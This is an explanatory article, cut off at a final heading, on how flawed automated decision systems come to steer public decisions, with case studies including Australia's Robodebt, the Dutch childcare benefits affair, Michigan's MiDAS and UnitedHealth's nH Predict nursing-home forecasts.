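# How Flawed Automated Decision Systems Can Come to Steer Society

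## What does it mean for an automated system to steer a decision?

An automated decision system is software whose output determines or informs a decision about a person or a policy. The output may be a score, a rank, a flag, a sum of money or a written recommendation. Governments used such systems well before today's chatbots. Reason's *Welcoming Our New Algorithmic Overlords?*, a 2016 magazine article, reports that staff at the US Social Security Administration used algorithms when evaluating benefit claims, the Internal Revenue Service used them to pick taxpayers for audit, and police departments used them to predict where crime would occur. Many such decisions are high-stakes because they can cause someone to lose income, liberty, health, work or legal status, and they are hard to undo.

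Officially, a person or an office makes the decision and the software helps. The worry is that a tool an institution acquired to serve its purpose ends up determining that purpose.

An automated system can steer a decision without anyone handing over authority. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece by technology executive Tony Bader, describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score. Both still sign off on the outcome. But the software has already fixed which candidates the recruiter notices, in what order they appear, and what happens if the recruiter clicks "approve". The recruiter keeps the formal authority, but much of the real influence comes earlier in the process. Bader does not measure how often this happens, but the distinction is still useful because an institution's records usually show only who signed.

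### From target to appeal

A benefits agency that wants to use software to stop fraud must first choose a target, the thing the software will predict or check. The agency has no list of actual frauds, so it uses past cases in which investigators concluded there was fraud as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. Institutions mostly settle on targets for which they already have data, according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning. Its example is a college that cares about academic promise, varied interests and what a student would add to campus life, but trains a model to predict grades. After that, anyone who wants to debate the college's goals has to debate the choice of target.

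Committees that write rules by hand can also be vague about their purposes. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on US housing assistance, in which authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely stated their reasons. Having to name a target would have forced them to address those reasons openly.

The next stage is data, where judgement can be lost because the software accepts only evidence that fits a field its designer created. The same chapter describes an assessment for state-provided home care that asked about foot problems. The assessor entered "none" for a person who was an amputee. A caseworker deciding the claim face to face would have seen that the answer was absurd.

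The software then reduces the data to a score. Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), argue that scoring favours whatever is easy to count, even where something else would be a better guide, and that this changes the decision itself. An official who used to consider whether a claimant's story made sense now looks at how high the score is.

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the agency acts. This is a policy decision, because it determines how many honest people the agency will trouble for each fraud it finds. Accuracy figures don't settle where the threshold should be. The textbook chapter puts typical child-protection models at 0.7 to 0.8 on a measure called AUC. This means that, given one child who goes on to have the predicted outcome and one who doesn't, the model gives the first child the higher score 70 to 80% of the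 time. It doesn't establish how high a score should be before a social worker visits, let alone before a court removes a child. If an agency keeps the threshold that came with the product, the vendor has made that decision.

An automated system can also steer a decision through its default action, which is what happens if nobody intervenes, such as a letter, a hold on payment or an outright refusal. In a busy office, the default is the outcome in most cases because departing from it takes extra work.

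Many institutions add a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. A looser arrangement, "on the loop", lets the software run by itself while somebody watches and can step in. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the score has nothing to weigh it against. There is also the matter of blame. Reason asks how likely a judge is to free a defendant with a high-risk score, and one can see why the answer might be "not very", whatever the judge privately thinks of the score. (Psychologists also study automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking.)

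An appeal is the last chance for human judgement to affect a decision. European law gives people fairly generous rights to challenge automated decisions. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people refuse decisions made solely by software if the consequences for them are legal or comparably serious. Where the law permits such a decision, they can demand human intervention and contest it. It is open to argument whether "solely" covers decisions that an official approved without reading. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played. But an explanation can be accurate and still useless, as the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale pointed out in 2017. A letter stating that a claimant's risk score was 0.83, for example, does not show the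 claimant what might need correcting.

### Rules, predictions and text

Some systems apply fixed rules that people wrote and programmers turned into code. These systems can go wrong without machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used simple arithmetic and raised false welfare debts. Programmers can mistranslate a policy, and where the policy is vague, they have to fill the gaps themselves and so, in effect, make policy. However, someone with access to the code can, in principle, trace why a case came out as it did.

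In statistical prediction, an algorithm rather than a programmer derives the rule from past cases, by finding the pattern of inputs that best matches a chosen target. The target is sometimes an outcome, such as whether borrowers repaid, and sometimes people's earlier decisions, as when software learns to grade essays from teachers' marks. Such software can reproduce the teachers' prejudices and also depart from their reasoning. For example, a model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may match the marks quite well without checking whether the essay makes sense.

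A language model is a system trained to produce text, and an official can ask it to summarise a file, assess an applicant or recommend a course of action. Nobody has to choose a target or set a threshold first, so an institution can skip two of the points at which it would otherwise have had to state its policy. The output is also written in sentences, with reasons, which makes it look much more like a colleague's memo than a number does. An agent is a language model that also carries out steps of the work.

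In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) put predictive, text-producing and agentic systems under a single definition, because those in charge can use any of them to avoid answering for their choices. That seems right for accountability, since which kind of software stopped their payments matters less to claimants than whether anyone can explain why.

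### When an error becomes an action

A bad book recommendation wastes an evening for the person who received it, and that person can ignore the next one. An error that triggers an official action falls on a third party, who typically never saw the output. Software also repeats the error in every case that fits, whereas a careless caseworker can mishandle only one caseload. By the time anyone notices, the action may be irreversible. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972) gave an example in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. On 11 September 1971, one programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at the same moment, which would not have happened if the error had only appeared in a printed report.

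The amount of harm also depends on arithmetic that people tend to get wrong. Suppose 1,000,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them are committing fraud. This 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have what the system is looking for. Suppose also that the system catches 90% of the people committing fraud and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
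| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flags, 9,000 are correct, or about 15%. The other 49,500 are false positives, cases that the system flags although there is no fraud. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The share is low here mainly because fraud is rare. If 10% of claimants were fraudulent, two out of three flags from the same software would be correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether flags are correct, because this system classifies about 95% of claimants correctly, while a system that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

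The flags are rather useful if they only open an inquiry. Investigators who picked 58,500 files at random would expect to find 585 frauds, while the same number of flagged files contains 9,000. Most of the people flagged are honest, and they get a letter and perhaps some tiresome paperwork, which is a real burden but usually one they can recover from.

If the flag stops the payment, the agency cuts off 49,500 honest people to stop 9,000 dishonest ones, and some of the 49,500 will miss rent before anyone hears their appeal. Even if good reviewers check each flag first, clearing four out of five wrong ones and letting every right one stand, 9,900 honest claimants still lose their money, more than the number of frauds caught. The software is the same in all these versions, and only the default action someone attached to it changes.

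### Judgement, calculation and rule by algorithm

Such worries predate machine learning in government. Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, raised them in a 1972 essay concerned mainly with the Pentagon. He complained that policy makers had handed their decisions to technology they did not understand while maintaining the illusion that they were still deciding. Teams of programmers had built the large military systems over years and then moved on, leaving officials to apply criteria that no one knew explicitly or dared to change. "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says,'" Weizenbaum concluded, so nobody had a basis for challenging it.

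The central distinction in Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* is between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that one can program, while choosing takes judgement, which draws on non-mathematical things like emotion. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some of them right, but argues that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would decide on bases that no human being should be willing to accept.

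The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gave the worry a more careful form. "Algocracy" is Danaher's word for governance in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part, and it does not mean machines seizing power. Danaher separates two complaints about it. One is hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data, which is a privacy matter. The other is opacity, the inability of those who use or are subject to a system to find out how it reached an output. The argument runs on opacity:

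- Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it.
- Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
- So that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Opacity has several sources, and they call for different answers. Some opacity is deliberate. New York City does not tell families how its school-admissions algorithm works, and officials cite trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical of both reasons. They argue that gaming is a serious risk only if the system relies on a weak proxy, people can easily change the characteristic it measures, and the change raises their score without making them more deserving. People can't game a criterion such as age, for example, because they can't change it. As for trade secrecy, a vendor that built a custom system under a government contract has already been paid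 for the innovation. Other opacity is technical, because even experts can't fully follow the mathematics of some models. Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate this problem, since an agency can disclose a lot about any model. Opacity also comes from accumulation. Weizenbaum described systems that had become patchworks, and Danaher sees the same thing in algorithms grafted onto older algorithms until no single person understands the whole.

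Danaher concedes that algorithms could help understaffed revenue agencies find tax evaders and, if designed carefully, might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. Danaher therefore does not recommend simply switching them off. Human review doesn't satisfy Danaher either, because reviewers can't check a system that nobody can interpret, and even when experts can interpret it, citizens and courts must take the experts' word for it.

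The premise about comprehension seems the weakest point, because people already live under tax codes and drug approvals that they could not explain. Danaher replies that this is a compromise to overcome if possible, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. The premise requires that citizens be able to scrutinise the factors behind a decision, even if they don't understand every line of code. Knowing only that the system "finds likely tax evaders" is not enough for that.

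### Inaccuracy, deference and legitimacy

Critics of an automated system may argue that it is inaccurate, that people defer to it too much, or that it would be illegitimate even if it were accurate. These claims often appear together, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another.

Judging a system's accuracy requires comparing its outputs with what turned out to be true. They also need to be compared with whatever the agency would do otherwise, and human decisions can be poor. Solove and Matsumi use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines will do better because people are biased, slow and inconsistent. They reject it as far too optimistic for decisions about people, because machines decide in a different way and can carry bias of their own. The textbook chapter objects to comparing software with individual people at all. Software in these settings mostly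 replaces bureaucracies, which have procedures for giving reasons and correcting mistakes because individual officials are unreliable.

Accuracy figures for the software cannot establish that people defer to it too much. That requires evidence of what officials do with the output, especially when it is wrong. An inaccurate fraud detector that every caseworker ignores wastes money but stops no payments. Following a system closely is not a fault if it makes fewer errors than the people following it, so a claim of too much deference also needs some account of how much would be right. Courts have relied on an optimistic view of how officials use such systems. Solove and Matsumi cite *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a reoffending score at sentencing, reasoning that it gave the judge "more complete information". Whether judges treat the score as one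 more piece of information or let it displace the rest is an empirical question.

The problem of legitimacy remains even when both improve. If the false-positive rate in the fraud example fell from 5% to 0.1%, 90% of the flags would be right, but a claimant whose payment stopped and who could not learn why would have the same complaint as before. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) explains this in terms of what people can accept. Research on procedural justice finds that people more readily accept even adverse decisions when authorities give reasons they can understand, and without reasons an accurate decision looks arbitrary. However, this is evidence about how people react, and they may accept a process that doesn't deserve it.

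Philosophers disagree about whether opacity is what makes rule by algorithm illegitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the resulting violations of people's rights and of obligations owed to them. The paper adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant way, so anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate must find new grounds. This problem is greatest where software governs outright. A benefits agency that keeps the formal authority to decide also keeps its duties, so if it stops a payment and cannot give the claimant a reason, it has broken an identifiable duty.

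## How did faulty systems come to cut benefits and raise false debts?

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an automated decision system raising false debts. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayment from current and former social security recipients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how it happened. A law blog's post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), quotes its report's overview at length. The software compared two income figures, divided one of them by a number of fortnights, and raised a debt if the result was too high.

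### The checks that Robodebt removed

For years before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year officers investigated about 20,000 files in which the gap was large and an overpayment seemed likely. Before deciding whether to raise a debt, they read the file, contacted the recipient, and, if the figures still disagreed, required the employer to give more precise pay details.

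Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the inquiry. Under the original plan, which covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, the department would act on the employer's figure unless the recipient disproved it. It wrote to recipients, telling them to explain the difference online. If a recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the software spread that figure evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit. If the result was lower than what the recipient had been paid, the difference became a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty. The department then took the money out of current benefits, seized tax refunds or called in debt collectors.

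The department wanted as little staff involvement as possible because the savings depended on it. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself. Officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches in the tax records meant a corresponding amount of recoverable debt. But a mismatch is only a sign of a possible overpayment, and the commission thought officers had probably already been finding most of the recoverable money by reviewing 20,000 files a year.

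### How averaging invented income

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned each fortnight, so that someone gets help in any fortnight when they earn nothing. But employers only had to tell the tax office what they had paid over the financial year. The software divided that total evenly across fortnights to estimate what the person had earned in each one.

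For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the next 13 fortnights on benefit, earning nothing. They truthfully declare no income for the second half of the year. The employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13, working | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
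|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Error | A$1,000 too low | A$1,000 too high |

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (These rates are invented to keep the sums easy.) The imaginary A$1,000 then cuts the entitlement by A$400 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the software finds an overpayment of A$5,200, and the penalty brings the demand to A$5,720, though the person owes nothing. The earnings missing from the first half of the year don't cancel the error, because the person drew no benefit in those fortnights.

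Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people who claim income support have irregular earnings, which is often why they need it. The software would have found no debt here if the employer had given exact dates, because it would have spread the A$26,000 over only the 13 fortnights worked. But employers often gave the whole financial year instead. The department had used averaging before Robodebt, though in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings.

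### Who had to disprove the debt

Robodebt made recipients prove they did not owe money, sometimes for periods five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had since gone out of business, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former boss they had been on benefits.

Many people never saw the letter because the department sent it to the address it had on file, which for former recipients could be years out of date. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have predicted that most people would not respond and that averaging would usually follow. Officials also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

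People who replied could end up owing just as much. The website displayed the employer's name and the annual total and asked the recipient to confirm them. People who saw that their annual income was correct clicked to agree, with no warning that the software would then average it and charge them. According to the department's figures in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017. The notices didn't explain how the software had calculated the debt, so even people who suspected a mistake couldn't check it.

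### Five years of legal advice

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law because the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing saying that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

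In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The anti-corruption commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because key admissions would not be allowed as evidence in a criminal trial.

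The flaw became public soon after the online system went into full operation in September 2016, when the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. By December newspapers were full of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. The scheme continued for almost three more years:

- In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. Officials had shown the Ombudsman's office a new internal advice supporting averaging, and explained away the 2014 advice with an untrue account of changes to the process. Ministers went on to cite the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.
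- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. It corrected the individual cases and carried on, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.
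- In 2019 two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. The government recalculated one debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, but it also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging that November.

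Whiteford (2021), writing before the inquiry, found that the government had ignored evidence that the scheme was unlawful from as early as 2017. Documents uncovered by the Royal Commission show that such evidence existed in 2014, so the officials who designed the scheme were warned about the error from the start. The government stopped the scheme only about five years later, when it faced the prospect of losing in court.

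### The cost of Robodebt

The Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Justice Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, including those of recipients who took their own lives.

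Some people who received letters had been overpaid. The Royal Commission doubted that many of them owed enough to justify disrupting their lives years later, and nobody knows how many of the debts were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected through averaging and to cancel the rest. A class action settlement of about A$112 million followed in 2021. The Royal Commission's hearings then exposed thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious allegation, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That allegation led to a new settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier payments.

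Claimants can take a fixed sum or ask for an individual assessment. Most people who repaid money they did not owe can get a fixed sum of A$1,750. People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had repaid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. An individual assessment can bring more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after someone close to them died, if the debt contributed to the death. According to The New Daily (2026), about 125,000 people registered, and the scheme's total cost to the government is above A$2.4 billion. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to run until March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026. Payments based on individual assessments will begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after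 the scheme ended.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a statistical model helped choose which families to investigate, but the ruinous debts came largely from how officials and courts treated those families once an investigation began.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance, and the tax authority settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how it worked. An official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation of the score. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score. Parents don't need Dutch citizenship to qualify for the benefit, only lawful residence, which the authority could have checked directly. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled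 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

A high score only led to an investigation. A separate rule determined the size of the debt. Parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs lost the right to the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family received €10,000 and had to add €2,000 of its own, but could prove paying only €1,700. The tax authority would reclaim the full €10,000, instead of making a proportionate correction for the missing €300. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so for years appeals against it had almost no chance of success.

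The government's criteria for recognising victims also show how much of the harm came from official practice. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament, lists five signs that officials treated a parent with bias: stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too wide a range of documents, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, failing to ask again when a document was missing, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. An official could do all five without any software. The model helped decide who would face this treatment, partly by nationality. But many families came under suspicion through fraud investigations of whole childcare agencies, so removing the model would not have prevented the affair.

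The debts could then grow because the authority deducted them from a family's other benefits. The news site De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports a judgment about one mother's case. Over eight benefit years, the tax authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her, some of it rightly. It took the money partly from her housing and healthcare benefits. When it also seized part of her wages, she had €1,359 a month left out of about €3,718 gross. She said she had lost two homes because of the debts, which the state did not dispute. The court in The Hague held that the state had given too little attention to her three children's interests and must compensate them as well, though the court called the family's case exceptional.

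The affair came to light slowly. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped three years earlier. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

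### Compensation in the Netherlands

Almost seven years after the Council of State changed course, the Dutch government is still working out whom to pay and how much. It had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025 and had spent about €6.9 billion on the whole recovery operation, according to the minister's answers to questions from the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Recognised parents get at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The government initially rejected 14,805 parents after a quick test, then recognised them as victims after the full assessment.

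Parents whose losses were larger can claim more, but these claims are badly delayed. More than 20,000 parents had applied by June 2026, and the Ministerie van Financiën expects about 26,000 in total. The committee that originally handled the claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government now sends most of them through two quicker routes and aims to finish by the end of 2027. One route, run by a foundation, was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them.

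There is also a dispute about whether the state has paid the wrong people. The newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without being victims. According to Hart van Nederland's summary of the report, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

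The minister calls the report incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is about parents who lost their benefit for supposedly not answering letters. The authority's mailing records can show that it sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent responded, so the minister says nobody can judge a case from those records alone. Settling the dispute would require reassessing every family, which she refuses to do because of the distress and delay it would cause. She seems right about the records, but that also means she can't show that the NRC's figure is wrong.

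Authorities took children from some of the affected families into care, a consequence that money can't undo. The government had promised to review the files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review of all these cases would not go ahead for now.

### Simple rules and incomplete records

Simple systems can fail this way too. The Dutch model learned its rule from data, but a clerk with a calculator could have done Robodebt's averaging, and the rules behind the South African and British errors were even simpler.

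South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. The social security agency asked banks whether more than R624 had come into an applicant's account during the month, and refused the grant if it had. Any deposit could count as income, including a loan from a cousin or money the applicant was holding for a neighbour. Appealing did not help much, because applicants could not submit new evidence to explain a deposit. The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in 2023. In January 2025, nearly three years after the government introduced the bank checks, the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour, including on the meaning of income. The government appealed, and the hearing took place in August 2026.

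In the United Kingdom, the fault lay in missing data. Families can lose child benefit if they move abroad, so in 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, compared claims with Home Office travel records. If the records showed a parent leaving the country but not coming back, the authority suspended the payment and asked the family to prove that they still lived in the UK. But a family from Belfast that flew out of the local airport and came home through Dublin would cross the Irish land border without a passport check, so the records would not show their return. Other parents were wrongly recorded as having left because they had booked a flight and not taken it.

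During a pilot, HM Revenue and Customs had also checked payroll records, which show whether someone is still working in the UK, but it dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. Of about 23,800 families whose payments it suspended, more than 17,000 later turned out to be entitled. At least 71% of the suspensions were therefore false positives, which is not surprising if few claimants emigrate and the records often have gaps. Reporters at *The Detail*, a Northern Irish news site, and *The Guardian* exposed the problem in the autumn of 2025, within a few months of the expansion. This was fast compared with the other cases, perhaps because the families noticed at once that a regular payment had stopped and could easily show that they had never left.

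### False fraud findings in Michigan

MiDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, made findings of fraud as well as overpayment. When a claimant's records disagreed with an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of intentional fraud, although an unanswered message is no evidence of intent. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. In some cases the software also spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same mistake that Robodebt made in Australia about two years later.

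Claimants and their lawyers exposed the pattern, partly through a federal lawsuit in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of those findings and found that roughly 93% were wrong. In 2022, nine years after MiDAS began, it agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

### Medicaid eligibility software

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, has many eligibility categories. A person who no longer qualifies under one may still qualify under another, so the software has to check them all before it ends anyone's cover. Tennessee's system, which the consulting firm Deloitte built and the state launched in 2019, did not do this reliably. Families sued in 2020. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully ended people's cover, after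 evidence that the system had loaded wrong data, put people in the wrong households and failed to consider every category that might apply to them. Disabled people are especially at risk from the last error because they often qualify through less common categories.

Similar complaints continued in 2026, with reports that contractor-built software in several states was wrongly denying disabled people Medicaid. An executive at Deloitte, which has built such systems for many states, told KFF Health News in 2024 that the states own the software, direct how it operates and decide which policies it applies. That may well be correct as a matter of contract, and the Tennessee ruling was against the state, not Deloitte. For a patient whose cover has ended, though, it means that the firm is able to find the fault in the code but the state agency has the duty to correct the decision.

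## Why do institutions keep following a system that is wrong?

Some institutions don't know their system is wrong, but others keep following it even though people inside them do. Robodebt's officials had legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began, and people who work with a faulty system every day often notice its errors long before outsiders do. They may still go along with it because their employer rewards agreement or the software gives them no way to disagree. Sometimes a contractor earns more when it refuses a request, or a court treats the system's output as correct until somebody shows otherwise.

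### Targets for matching the forecast

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and people with disabilities. More than 31 million of them use Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide the cover. Older patients leaving hospital often need weeks of recovery in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it.

NaviHealth managed this decision for many insurers using a forecasting tool called nH Predict. The tool used a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of 6 million past patients, then produced an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. In *Finalist*, a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) investigated what happened to patients who recovered more slowly than forecast.

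Frances Walter was one of them. She was 85, lived alone in Wisconsin, and had a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer, Security Health Plan, refused further payment, a NaviHealth medical director cited that estimate and asserted that she had recovered too much to qualify for more care. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

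Walter stayed and appealed. She spent her life savings and had to enrol in Medicaid. More than a year later, a federal judge found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment and called its decision "at best, speculative". She died in late 2022.

A forecast like this one can be right on average and still be wrong for a large share of patients. People recover at different speeds, and complications such as pneumonia can appear after the software has produced its estimate. The length of past patients' stays can also be a poor measure of the care they needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some past patients had left nursing homes because they couldn't pay or had poor insurance. Their short stays count as evidence of how much care a similar patient needs.

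NaviHealth's case managers could correct for this because they followed individual patients and could recommend a longer stay. That became harder after UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought the company in 2020. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers' target for 2022 was to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast length. For 2023, the target was less than 1%.

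The company calculated this over all of a case manager's patients together. If the software allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. If one patient needed ten extra days, the case manager could meet the target only if the other nine left a total of nine days early. The 2023 figure also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who got worse and returned to hospital in the first week would apparently have improved the case manager's numbers.

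Former employees who described working under the targets objected to managers treating the software's estimate as a deadline. Most said little against the software itself, and several found it useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. According to one training document, if a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, case managers should mention the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, which included the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines.

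UnitedHealth disputes this account. It says medical directors decide when to refuse payment, using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool is a guide for families and care providers. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. The last point may be literally true, but a case manager can only change a total by changing when particular patients leave.

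Walter's case happened before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth and three years before the 3% target, so the targets can't have caused it. But it shows that a reviewer was already relying on the forecast. The evidence that managers later made it harder to depart from the forecast comes from the documents and the former employees' accounts. Ross and Herman interviewed only a few former staff, and nobody has published figures on how often nH Predict's estimates were too short.

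Appeals don't provide those figures either. Insurers or outside reviewers eventually reverse most of the nursing-home care refusals that patients contest, but those patients probably have stronger cases than the ones who don't appeal. Patients who won could also be refused again. Gloria Bent defeated two attempts to stop paying for her husband's care after brain surgery, but a third refusal arrived a few days after her second win. She lost that one, and her husband came home with a fever. He was back in hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from meningitis.

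The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. A judge let some of their claims proceed in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken*). In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents the families had requested in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit. The families also want to represent other patients, but as of August 2026 the court had not approved a class action, and the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the tool decided the patients' coverage.

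Federal regulators have said that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. Because the rule covers only the stated reason for a refusal, an insurer could comply on paper and still judge its staff by how closely their decisions match the prediction.

### Payment for saying no

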